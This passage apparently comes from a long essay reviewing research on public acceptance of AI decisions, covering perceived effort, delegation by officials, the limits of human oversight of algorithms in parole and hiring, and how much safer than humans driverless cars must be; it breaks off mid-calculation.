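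That arithmetic weakens the case for appeals less than it seems to. If wronged people are more likely to appeal, or if they bring new evidence, the reviewer will correct more mistakes than he introduces. The kind of mistake can also matter, as well as the number. It may be acceptable to wrongly pay 16 people a benefit in order to restore it to 16 others who depend on it, but it may not be acceptable to wrongly approve 16 dangerous operations.

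An organisation can also look for mistakes without waiting for complaints. Laqueur and Copus's *Machines Finding Injustice* proposes using predictive models of legal decisions to find outliers, so that overstretched review systems can examine those first. This could help people who would never have appealed. It would work less well against a program that makes the same mistake about everyone in the same situation, because none of those decisions would look unusual beside the others. One claimant's appeal can expose such a mistake, provided the office then checks the cases of people who did not appeal.

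## The effort people believe went into a decision

A woman who is refused a benefit may find the decision harder to accept from a program that took half a second than from an official who spent an afternoon on her file, even if both send the same letter with the same reasons and the same right of appeal. Effort could matter to her as a sign of quality, because careful work usually takes longer than careless work. It could also be a sign of respect, much as a hearing is, because the official spent time on her that he could have spent on something else.

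Neither inference applies easily to a machine. A program can check in half a second everything the official checked in an afternoon, so its speed is poor evidence of carelessness. And running it for ten more seconds involves almost no sacrifice for her sake.

### Effort as evidence of quality

People tend to judge the quality of something by how much effort they think went into it. Psychologists call this the effort heuristic, after a 2004 paper by Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt. In one of their experiments, people judged two paintings by the same artist. Some read that the first had taken her much longer than the second, and others read the reverse. People thought more highly of whichever painting they were told had taken longer.

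FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a 2023 paper by Ziano and colleagues that reproduced one of the original experiments but not another. A revised attempt at the second gave a mixed result.

What people infer from effort also depends on what they believe the task requires. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, led some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent, and found that their inferences from effort were highly malleable. Similarly, a parole board that decides in five minutes may seem skilled to someone who thinks good judgement comes from experience, but negligent to someone who thinks it comes from reading the whole file.

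### Watching a website work

Buell and Norton (2011) tested whether people value a machine's service more when it appears to work hard. For the first experiment in *The Labor Illusion*, they built a copy of a travel website and asked 266 people to search for the same trip. Some got the results at once. The rest waited between 10 and 60 seconds and saw either a progress bar alone or a progress bar with the names of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. Everyone got the same flights. Those who watched the search valued the service at 5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

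In a second experiment, 118 people tried two sites, one instant and one slow. When the slow site showed its work, 63% preferred it even though it took a minute, compared with 23% when it showed only a progress bar.

Seeing the work mattered more than how much work was done. In another version, participants noticed whether the site searched 3 or 36 sources, but the difference did not significantly change how much they valued the service. Buell and Norton propose that when people see the work, they feel the company has made an effort for them, and their gratitude leads them to value the service more. Their measurements fit that sequence. Buell, Kim and Tsay (2015), in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, similarly found that customers who could see the process behind a service provided by human staff thought the employees worked harder and appreciated them more.

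A traveller who gets a list of flights has lost nothing, though, and legitimacy matters most to people who lose. Buell and Norton's last experiment comes closer to that situation. Participants used an invented dating site that returned a single "perfect match" with either an attractive, an average or an unattractive photograph. These are the average values people placed on the service, out of 7, when any wait lasted 15 seconds:

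| Photograph | Instant result | Wait with progress bar | Wait with visible work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 3.34 | 3.05 | 4.06 |
| Unattractive | 3.24 | 3.23 | 2.47 |

Visible work made a good result seem better and a bad one seem worse. The groups were small, averaging about 14 people for each kind of wait and photograph, but the reversal was statistically significant across the whole experiment.

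If claimants react to refusals as dating-site users react to bad matches, a benefits office that shows how much work its program does will please the claimants it approves and further annoy the ones it turns down. But claimants may react differently, because a refusal can be correct, whereas a bad match is a failure by the site. A claimant who sees that the program read every document may conclude that it considered her case properly. In the robot-judge experiments by Chen and colleagues, people apparently rated the AI judge as less fair partly because they thought it less thorough, so showing claimants that the program was thorough might also help with those it refuses.

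### Slow people and slow algorithms

A long wait does not always count as effort well spent. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, report seven studies with 1,928 participants. In one, 486 people imagined being sales officers who had to consult either a colleague or a statistical algorithm called StatCast. They read that some forecasts had arrived immediately and others after a long pause, and rated the accuracy of each from 1 to 7:

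| Source of the forecast | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Answering slowly raised the colleague's rating by 1.51 points and lowered the algorithm's by 0.22. The slow algorithm still scored about as well as the slow colleague, and only the colleague who answered at once scored low.

Participants thought a slow forecast took more effort whether a person or an algorithm made it. But about four in five said forecasting sales was difficult for a human, and a similar share said it was easy for an algorithm. Participants who thought the person had tried harder also thought the person's forecast was more accurate, but the effort they attributed to the algorithm was unrelated to how accurate they thought its forecast was. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may instead take a slow algorithm to be faulty.

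The penalty also appeared when money was involved. In the final study, 200 people saw an algorithm's predictions for twelve football matches, along with how long each had supposedly taken, either one to three seconds or eleven to thirteen. They picked three predictions and earned five pence for each that came true. Of the 600 picks, 63.5% were quick predictions. In another football study, where each person saw only quick or only slow predictions, the gap between the two groups widened as people saw more predictions.

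If slowness counts against algorithms because the task seems easy, it should stop doing so when the task looks hard. Two studies with 100 people each tested this by varying how much information was available about a student or an employee. When only one or two facts were available, participants rated slow predictions as more accurate than quick ones. Efendić and colleagues conclude that difficulty matters more than who makes the prediction. But participants in both studies still gave humans more credit for slowness than they gave algorithms, so difficulty, as varied in these studies, does not explain the whole difference.

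In a supplementary study by the same team, however, people thought that forecasters of average expertise, human or algorithmic, were more accurate when they were slow. The title of a 2019 paper by Park, Barber and colleagues, *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, also states the reverse of Efendić's finding. Park and colleagues had important decisions in mind, such as parole, where they thought a slower response might be worthwhile.

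### AI that reasons in view

StatCast was a formula, and people don't expect a formula to need time to think. Many current AI systems, however, reason at length before they answer, and some show part of that reasoning. Their users may have learned to expect a wait when a question is hard.

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use a chatbot for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a colleague. The chatbot began each answer after about 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Participants rated its answers as more thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds (6.09 and 6.11 out of 7) than after 2 (5.76). They found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2, but 20 seconds brought no clear gain, and trust did not change significantly. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking,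 while others suspected a bad connection or a fault.

These participants sat through the delay and then read the answer, whereas Efendić's participants read a description of the delay and often had no way to check the forecast. This difference may explain part of the disagreement, because people who can see that an answer is good have less reason to suspect a fault.

In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to describe a bad habit and a painful situation to a chatbot. For some, the chatbot first displayed a short piece of reasoning for five seconds, about its aim of being supportive or of relying on expert knowledge. The supportive text raised ratings of empathy from 45.8 to 55.6 out of 100. The expert text raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6. Neither text significantly changed how competent the chatbot seemed or how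 respectfully people felt it treated them.

So appearing to think made the chatbot seem warmer or more trustworthy, but it did not clearly make people feel respected, and feeling respected is one of the two reasons effort was supposed to matter. The result could have other explanations, because the group that saw no text also had no five-second pause, and the text described the chatbot's intentions rather than how it reached its advice. One participant still believed that the chatbot had been "deliberating my circumstances".

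These findings suggest that when an AI makes decisions about people, showing long reasoning helps if the case looks hard and hurts if it looks easy. A program may seem broken if it takes two minutes to compare an income with a fixed limit, but careful if it spends that time on a prisoner's record. The prisoner might also find a mistake in the reasoning, and then its content would matter more than its length.

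This is an inference from studies of flights, sales forecasts and slogans. Efendić and colleagues left high-stakes decisions to future research, and Tan and colleagues did not vary the stakes. Cox and colleagues found that the displayed text had much the same effect whether people discussed a habit or a painful feeling, but that compares two kinds of advice, not two levels of harm. The direct evidence shows that signs of effort change how people rate a service or a piece of advice when little depends on it, but not that they make anyone accept a refusal or that they matter more when a refusal does more damage.

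### Judging the person who delegates

An official who hands a case to an AI may spend no time on it, no matter how long the AI works on it. People can therefore approve of the AI's effort but still disapprove of the official's.

Most evidence on how people judge those who rely on AI comes from the workplace. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) cites two experiments. Reif and colleagues found penalties for workers who use AI, and Yang and colleagues found that physicians thought peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills.

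Almog's own experiment shows that workers expect such judgements and change their behaviour to avoid them. He hired 450 freelancers to sort images into categories. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch. An evaluator would help decide who was invited back for a job at twice the pay. Some knew the evaluator would see only their final accuracy, and others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

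When their reliance on the AI was visible rather than private, workers switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They also spent about 10% longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate. Telling workers that the evaluator knew of their strong record did not remove the effect.

To find out what the workers were afraid of, Almog then let them choose whether their public feedback would emphasise effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. The share choosing confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also reveal how much they had used the AI. The workers apparently worried more about seeming unable to trust their own judgement than about seeming lazy.

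Their fear was well founded. Returning workers rated one another, and their pay depended only on the future accuracy of the person they were matched with. They lowered their ratings slightly more for three extra uses of the AI than for one wrong answer.

A parole official who expects the same treatment might overrule a good recommendation to show independent judgment, and a prisoner would suffer for it. But Almog's evaluators were choosing someone to hire, whereas a prisoner may care much more about whether the official took his case seriously than about the official's talent. The workplace findings make it plausible that people subject to a decision also think less of those who delegate it, but the studies didn't test this.

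### Avoiding the burden of a hard choice

The complaint has a moral version. Some decisions, such as whether to grant parole, can badly hurt someone whichever way they go. On this view, an official with the power to decide owes the people at risk more than a correct answer. The official should face the harm the decision may do, weigh it, and live with having caused it. An official who hands the decision to a machine keeps the position but escapes that burden, so the delegation looks like evasion even if the machine chooses well.

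This differs from the objection that machines lack a mind, because the fault lies with the official. It also predicts that people will resist delegation more as the moral weight of a decision grows, since an official who lets a program rank potholes isn't shirking a painful duty.

Research on human decision-makers offers some indirect support. Efendić and colleagues cite a 2000 paper by Tetlock and others on two kinds of moral choice. When a decision sets one grave value against another, such as one life against another, observers trust someone more for taking a long time over it. When it sets a grave value against something like money, long thought makes the person look worse. A parole board seems conscientious if it agonises over releasing a dangerous prisoner, but not if it spends an hour considering whether to free him in return for a donation. Observers in such cases seem to treat time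 as evidence of the decision-maker's character as well as the decision's quality. Tetlock's comparison does not show whether they hold it against an official that a machine did the deliberating.

One weakness of the argument is that people hand painful choices to juries, committees and specialists without much reproach, so delegation alone can't be what is wrong. The critic could reply that a juror takes on the responsibility a judge gives up, while a program leaves nobody responsible. That reply works only if the official really does give up responsibility. Suppose he spends months comparing the program's decisions with his parole board's, finds that the board keeps more harmless men in prison and releases more dangerous ones, and publicly accepts responsibility for every case the program decides. He has faced what his choice may do to people. If he refused to delegate so that he could go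 on agonising over each file, he would be protecting his own conscience while harming the prisoners.

Onlookers may not see the months an official spends testing a program before adopting it. An experiment could describe a parole program to everyone as equally accurate and vary only whether the official adopted it after long testing or to clear his desk. It could then repeat the comparison with a program for pothole repairs. If acceptance rose with the official's effort, and rose more for parole than for potholes, people would be objecting partly to how he delegated. If acceptance stayed the same regardless of effort, the appearance of shirking would explain little of their resistance.

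## What human oversight adds

An official who hands parole decisions to a program can look as if he is avoiding a painful duty. Human oversight, where a person supervises, approves or can override an automated decision, seems to address that concern because the official still has to deal with the cases. It also seems to protect prisoners, since someone might notice the program's mistakes. But oversight covers very different arrangements, and some leave the official with little to do.

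### From advice to full automation

A parole program could have any of these roles:

| Arrangement | What the program does | What happens if the official does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AI informs | Gives a risk score or summarises the file | Nobody decides the case |
| AI recommends | Proposes release or refusal | Nobody decides the case |
| A human approves | Drafts a decision that needs a signature | The decision waits |
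| A human can override | Decides, unless the official steps in | The program's decision stands |
| AI decides alone | Decides, and no official can step in | The program's decision stands |

An overworked official causes delays if she has to approve each decision, but lets mistakes through if she only has the power to override. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, gives three common terms for the human's position. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors the system and handles exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets its objectives and reviews its overall performance. Someone over the loop might notice that a parole program refuses too many young men, but would not read individual prisoners' files.

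Human oversight can also be only a formality. If an official signs every draft without reading it, the program in practice makes the decisions alone.

### Politicians and AI in the EU budget

*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) tested whether people accept AI in politics more readily when politicians keep the final say. In April 2019, 572 members of a German online panel read about how the European Union divides its annual budget. Some read that EU politicians decided, some that AI decided alone, and some that AI suggested a budget and politicians then passed it. The budget was the same in all three versions.

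The table shows how much each use of AI raised or lowered ratings compared with politicians deciding alone. All scales ran from 1 to 5.

| What respondents rated | AI suggests, politicians pass | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' say in the decision | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Fairness and appropriateness of the process | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| Achieving the budget's goals | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.22 |
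| Acceptance of the decision | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.35 |

Respondents thought citizens had less say whenever AI took part, but otherwise rated the mixed procedure about the same as the existing one. The later German experiment on wind turbines, in which officials approved the AI's proposals, found a similar pattern.

Starke and Lünich conclude that people see AI alone as illegitimate, but their data support a milder conclusion. AI alone scored only about a third of a point lower on fairness and acceptance, and its average for achieving the budget's goals was 3.15, slightly above the middle of the scale. The mixed procedure may also be somewhat worse than it looks, because the margin of error allows a true deficit of up to about a quarter of a point on the fairness of the process.

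The panel members were volunteers with more education than the general German population. They had no information about how often the politicians would change the AI's suggestions, so they could imagine anything from a line-by-line debate to a formality.

### How much human involvement people want

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, varied how much work the human did. They recruited 1,598 Americans on Mechanical Turk and assigned each one of four procedures. In the first, a human analysed every case and decided. In the second, an algorithm assessed every case, but the human always analysed it separately before deciding. In the third, the human usually relied on the algorithm and only sometimes analysed the case separately. In the last, the algorithm decided and nobody could override it.

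Each participant read about the same procedure in three settings: sending police to areas with a high risk of violent crime, admitting pupils to a school, and placing refugees where they were likely to find work. These are the average fairness ratings, from 1 to 7:

| Setting | Human alone | Algorithm, human always analyses | Algorithm, human sometimes analyses | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
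| Policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

Across the three settings, people preferred an algorithm combined with a full human analysis to a human working alone. Occasional human analysis, where the human usually just followed the algorithm, raised the algorithm's rating by 0.20 points, a little over a third of the 0.56 points added by constant analysis. Overall, occasional analysis scored about as well as leaving everything to a human, but it scored clearly worse in school admissions.

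The result also depended on who the human decision-maker was. Participants rated a police officer deciding alone no fairer than an algorithm deciding alone, but they rated a school admissions board much fairer than an algorithm.

Participants expected an algorithm combined with constant human analysis to be the most accurate procedure, which partly explains why they rated it the fairest. Expected accuracy did not explain why they rated the algorithm deciding alone as less fair. They thought it was about as accurate as a human, and the gap in fairness ratings hardly changed when Hermstrüwer and Langenbach controlled for expected accuracy. People therefore seem to want something from human involvement besides fewer mistakes.

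The best-rated procedure saves no labour, because a human still has to analyse every case. An agency that buys a program to cut costs has a reason to choose occasional analysis instead, and these ratings suggest that it would often lose little public approval. But light oversight had no detectable effect in the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, whereas an overseer raised ratings considerably in Waldman and Martin's study, especially in serious decisions.

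### Letting people adjust an algorithm

The people who use a program also want some control over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to forecast how well high-school students had done on a mathematics test. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned them more money.

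Only 32% of participants who could not change the model's forecasts chose to use it. The share rose to 73% among those who could overrule it for 10 of the 20 students, and to 76% among those who could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

A second experiment tested how much control 816 people needed over a model's forecasts before they would choose to use it. Of those who couldn't change the forecasts, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% among those limited to 2, who adjusted by 1.33 on average. People apparently wanted some control, but the amount made little difference.

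In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts than people who could not. They did better because more of them used the model, which was more accurate than their own guesses.

In Sele and Chugunova (2024), *Putting a human in the loop*, human adjustments instead made forecasts slightly less accurate. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, did a similar forecasting task but chose between an algorithm and another person whose forecasts were equally accurate. When they had to hand over the forecast completely, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Being able to adjust the forecast raised this by 7 percentage points, but the adjustments increased the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles (p = 0.04).

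The two results are compatible, because the effect of control on accuracy depends on what people would do without it. Suppose that a model is wrong by 17.5 percentiles, that people's adjustments add 0.6, and that people who reject the model are wrong by 23. The last figure is invented. With the shares from Dietvorst's first experiment, the average errors would be:

no adjustments allowed: 0.32 × 17.5 + 0.68 × 23 = 21.2

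adjustments allowed: 0.76 × 18.1 + 0.24 × 23 = 19.3

Control reduces the error here because people are more willing to use the model when they have it. If an employer requires everyone to use the model, control raises the error from 17.5 to 18.1. A parole board that has already adopted a program is in the same position as that employer, so letting officials adjust the scores helps prisoners only if the changes improve the scores.

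### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a multidisciplinary framework from 2026, proposes that effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Experiments with reviewers show that the first two conditions are often not met.

In Zurich, participants adjusted 64% of the forecasts with smaller errors but only 60% of those with the largest errors, and they changed the worst forecasts by less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake". A likely reason is that participants had the same nine facts about each student that the algorithm used, so a misleading record would distort both the forecast and the participant's judgment of it. A parole officer who has met the prisoner may know something that isn't in the program's data, but an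 officer who reads only the data that went into the score has little chance of spotting the program's worst mistakes.

Seeing the AI's answer can also distort a reviewer's judgement. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely defendants were to be guilty. A supposed AI system gave correct assessments in the first two cases and a wrong one in the third. In the third case, 66% of participants who gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the assessment first.

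Making reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the AI's recommendation did not clearly help them correct its errors. When participants who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it, 43% gave the right answer, compared with 34% of those who saw the AI's assessment first, and the difference was not significant. Most participants in both groups did not simply accept the AI's error, but many moved to a "medium" probability of guilt, which was also wrong. Seeing the AI's assessment first did make people more accurate in the cases the AI had got right.

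A second experiment by Agudo and colleagues used clearer evidence and had people rate guilt from 0 to 100. People who saw the AI's wrong assessment before judging rated innocent-looking defendants at 28, compared with 18 among people who judged first. The AI's error raised their ratings but did not persuade them that the defendants were guilty.

Professionals may not do better. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, gave about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany recommendations for hiring or lending. Some recommendations came from a fair AI and others from one that discriminated. The professionals rejected nearly half of the recommendations, but they followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, in 55% of cases. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the study, concludes that human oversight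 alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

Compliance can be much higher. A TechRepublic headline cites research that recruiters follow AI's biased hiring recommendations 90% of the time, and HRD's *Is your AI hiring system making you racist?* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants "mirrored the AI". In Catalonia, officials who use RisCanvi, a program that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to research cited by Agudo and colleagues. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. The label could still be useful if other prisoners reoffend much less often, but an official who read "high risk" as "will reoffend" would usually be wrong.

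*Beyond accuracy* (2026), an experiment on using AI to classify documents, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs the system sends for review. If a parole program sends officials only the cases it is unsure about, the officials will never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI at work. Reviewers at work may know more than the participants in these experiments and have more reason to care, but they may also have less time and hundreds of similar files to read. The existing results support the recommendation in a policy brief by Walter (2023) that organisations should rely on human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand, but they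 don't show that oversight always fails.

### More acceptance without fewer errors

Like a reviewer who hears appeals, an overseer can spoil right decisions as well as correct wrong ones. For decisions with two possible answers, the result is:

error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

Here e is the program's error rate, c is the share of its wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of its right decisions that the reviewer spoils. Suppose a parole program is wrong in 10% of cases, and an official corrects 30% of its mistakes but spoils 5% of its right decisions:

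0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.115

The official corrects 30 mistakes in every thousand cases but adds 45, so the error rate rises from 10% to 11.5%. To reduce errors, she would have to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. If the program erred in only 1% of cases, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

Waldman and Martin's estimates for parole suggest that people would rate the supervised program's legitimacy about 17 points higher, even if they knew that it made more mistakes. An overseer added about 19 points to the rating, while the official's 1.5 extra errors per hundred would lower it by less than 2.

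*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and finds two flaws. People mostly cannot do the oversight that the policies expect of them, and the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the front-line worker who signed the decision, even though the agency chose the program and the vendor built it. Policymakers still find human oversight attractive. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government.

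Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. An agency might object that nobody tests its unaided officials this way. If those officials make mistakes in 20% of parole cases, a program with a poor reviewer and an error rate of 11.5% is an improvement, and the reviewer's presence may persuade the public to accept it. That is a reasonable defence of the program, but it doesn't justify telling prisoners that the reviewer protects them from the program's errors.

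### Someone to hold responsible

Defenders of oversight can reply that it makes someone accountable for a decision as well as catching errors. A prisoner refused parole may want a person to answer for the refusal, and a program can't resign, apologise or face a disciplinary hearing. This could explain why Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants disliked an algorithm deciding alone even though they thought it was about as accurate as a human.

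But signing off on a decision does not make someone responsible for it in any useful sense. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions for meaningful human control. The system's behaviour must respond to human reasons (tracking), and that behaviour must be traceable to a human who understood the system and could influence it. An official who approves sixty refusals an hour, can't explain the scores and gets into trouble for disagreeing with them does not meet the second condition. Blaming her would tell the prisoner who approved the refusal but would not change the program.

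The head of the parole board may meet both conditions better. She can choose what the program should aim for, learn how it fails and stop using it. Holding her responsible doesn't require an official to approve each decision. But a prisoner who wants someone to consider his particular case would still need an official with the time and authority to change the result.

### Testing oversight

An agency can measure c and s directly by mixing test files with known answers into its officials' normal work. The program's recommendation would be wrong in some of these files, and the officials wouldn't know which ones. *Beyond accuracy* also calls for tests of reviewers' actual decisions. The test files should include mistakes the program makes with high confidence, and the agency should count how many of them reach an official.

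Real parole outcomes can't replace such a test. When officials refuse a prisoner parole, nobody finds out whether he would have reoffended, so the only visible mistakes are wrongful releases, which make the news. Officials judged only by those mistakes could appear to improve just by refusing more people.

An agency needs different records to test responsibility. It could check whether officials can explain the decisions they sign, how often they change a decision after a prisoner raises something new, and whether they suffer for disagreeing with the program. It could also check whether repeated complaints lead the head of the board to change the program. If the officials can't explain their decisions and the complaints change nothing, nobody is really in charge, even though there is someone to blame.

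## How acceptance moves as AI gets better

Adding a human overseer can make people more willing to accept a parole program, even if the program makes just as many mistakes. Reducing the mistakes should also increase support, because people rate a program lower for its stated errors. But this does not establish how much better than a parole board's members the program must be to gain acceptance, or whether some people would reject it even if it never erred.

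### The minimum acceptable improvement

A person's minimum acceptable improvement is the smallest advantage over human decision-makers at which that person will accept the AI. When the advantage consists of fewer errors, a simple measure is:

improvement = (human error rate − AI error rate) ÷ human error rate

If a parole board gets 20% of its cases wrong and a program gets 15% wrong, the program's error rate is 25% lower. Someone who requires at least a 10% improvement would accept the program, while someone who requires at least 50% would keep the board. Other people have a principle-based objection, meaning they oppose using AI for the decision however well it performs. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, call people who reject every improvement "never-switchers".

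Public acceptance at a given level of performance is the share of people whose minimum the AI has reached. Suppose 100 people are asked about replacing a board that errs in 20% of cases. Fifteen would accept a program that is merely as good, 20 want at least 10% fewer errors, 25 want 30% fewer, 20 want 50% fewer, and 20 would never switch. These figures are invented, but they show how acceptance would rise:

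| Improvement | Program's error rate | People who accept it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 15 |
| 10% | 18% | 35 |
| 30% | 14% | 60 |
| 50% | 10% | 80 |
| 100% | 0% | 80 |

Twenty-five people switch to the program when its error rate falls from 18% to 14%, but no more switch as it falls from 10% to zero. If researchers asked only about improvements of up to 30%, they would find 40 people still opposed. They might count all 40 as never-switchers, although half would switch for a better program.

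Higher stakes could raise the performance people require before they accept a program, in which case they will eventually accept one that is good enough. Higher stakes could also increase the number of people who would never switch to a program, however well it performs, and further progress will not change their minds.

### Better and cheaper at 940 jobs

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey of 2,357 American adults in which Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate the two kinds of resistance. Participants rated a sample drawn from 940 occupations. They rated each one twice, first for AI as it was at the time and then for an imagined AI that did the job better than humans and cost less.

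Support for replacing workers with AI rose from 30% to 58% of occupations. Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever its benefits. They conclude that "a small subset of sacrosanct occupations remains off-limits", including clergy, childcare workers and therapists. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, puts this group at 12% of occupations. It also reports that 94–96% of respondents approved of AI as a tool to help human workers.

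Repugnance explains only part of the remaining resistance. Even with the better AI, participants did not support automating 42% of occupations, but they considered only 12% morally off limits. They withheld support for the other 30% without finding automation wrong in itself. Some may have wanted a larger improvement, and others may not have believed in the imagined AI. Some may not have wanted people to lose their jobs, an objection that no improvement in the AI would address.

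The percentages count occupations, so they do not show how many people are never-switchers. The survey also described AI as getting better and cheaper at the same time, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Participants rated the same job twice, with only the AI changed, and may have felt they were expected to give a higher rating the second time.

The off-limits jobs have caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking and spiritual leadership in common, and do not seem to be simply the ones with the highest stakes. Participants readily accepted AI in the work of transportation planners, whose mistakes could cause many road deaths, but not in the work of clergy, whose mistakes are rarely fatal. Childcare involves both high stakes and care, so it can't show which of the two matters.

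### How safe a driverless car must be

An occupation involves many different decisions, and "better than a human" could mean slightly better or nearly perfect. Research on driverless cars is more precise because it measures how many accidents or deaths people would accept.

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. Some judged the risks of human driving and others the risks of self-driving cars. Each participant rated how acceptable they found a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. The researchers estimated how the share of people accepting a risk fell as the risk grew, then compared the levels of risk that equal shares of the two groups would accept.

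Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. Half of the Koreans would accept 1.0 death a year per 100,000 people from human driving, but only 0.22 from self-driving cars:

1.0 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 4.5

At that level of acceptance, self-driving cars would have to be about four and a half times as safe, which means 78% fewer deaths. Participants also judged risks of injury and of damage to property. The table shows how many times safer than human driving the self-driving cars had to be, averaged over several levels of acceptance:

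| Harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to property only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

This comparison keeps the task the same and changes only the harm, which few studies of stakes do. In both countries, people demanded the largest safety advantage when the harm was death, which suggests that higher stakes raise the minimum acceptable improvement. The increase is modest, though, and the Chinese participants demanded a smaller advantage for injuries than for damaged property. Liu and colleagues emphasise how similar the ratios are.

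A follow-up with 292 Chinese students suggests a reason why people demand extra safety from self-driving cars. The students imagined riding either with a taxi driver or in a self-driving car, each as safe as the average human driver. They found the risk less acceptable in the self-driving car, and lower trust in its driving explained the difference better than fear did. Some students may not have believed that the car was as safe as described. If so, part of the apparent demand for extra safety is doubt about the stated safety level.

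In the first of three studies in *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked 1,745 Americans to show on a slider how much safer than the average driver a ride would have to be before they took it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver for Uber or Lyft. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of the accidents average drivers have.

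Respondents were no more willing to ride with a human driver who was only 10% safer than average, so that 11% is not a judgement on machines in particular. They clearly preferred the human only when the car and the driver both avoided 75% or 90% of accidents. The aversion to the machine therefore came largely from people who wanted it to be close to perfect.

The median respondent also thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as he or she did. Someone who believes this has a good reason to turn down a car that is only 10% safer than average, and respondents who rated themselves as safer drivers did demand a safer car.

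Shariff and colleagues tested whether this overconfidence caused the demand by telling about half of 1,925 people that most drivers wrongly think they are better than average. This lowered participants' average rating of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the safety they required from a human driver, but did not significantly lower what they required from a self-driving car. Overall, participants wanted the human to be safer than 68% of drivers and the car to be safer than 79%. Overconfidence therefore does not explain why people require more safety from a self-driving car than from a human driver.

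### Where robotaxis already operate

By September 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had opened its driverless service to the public in 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Few Americans have tried such a service, however. In a February 2026 survey, 5% said they had ridden in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026).

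People who have ridden in a robotaxi trust the technology far more than people who have not. The market research firm JD Power (2024) found that 76% of riders were confident in fully self-driving vehicles, compared with 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20% of people in the general population who had not ridden in one. JD Power concludes that experience increases trust, but people who already trust the cars are also more likely to choose to ride in them.

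A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 361 of a city's 1,000 residents trusted driverless cars before any arrived. Fifty residents then try one, and 38 of those fifty already trusted the cars. Even if no ride changes anyone's mind, the survey results would be:

riders: 38 ÷ 50 = 76%

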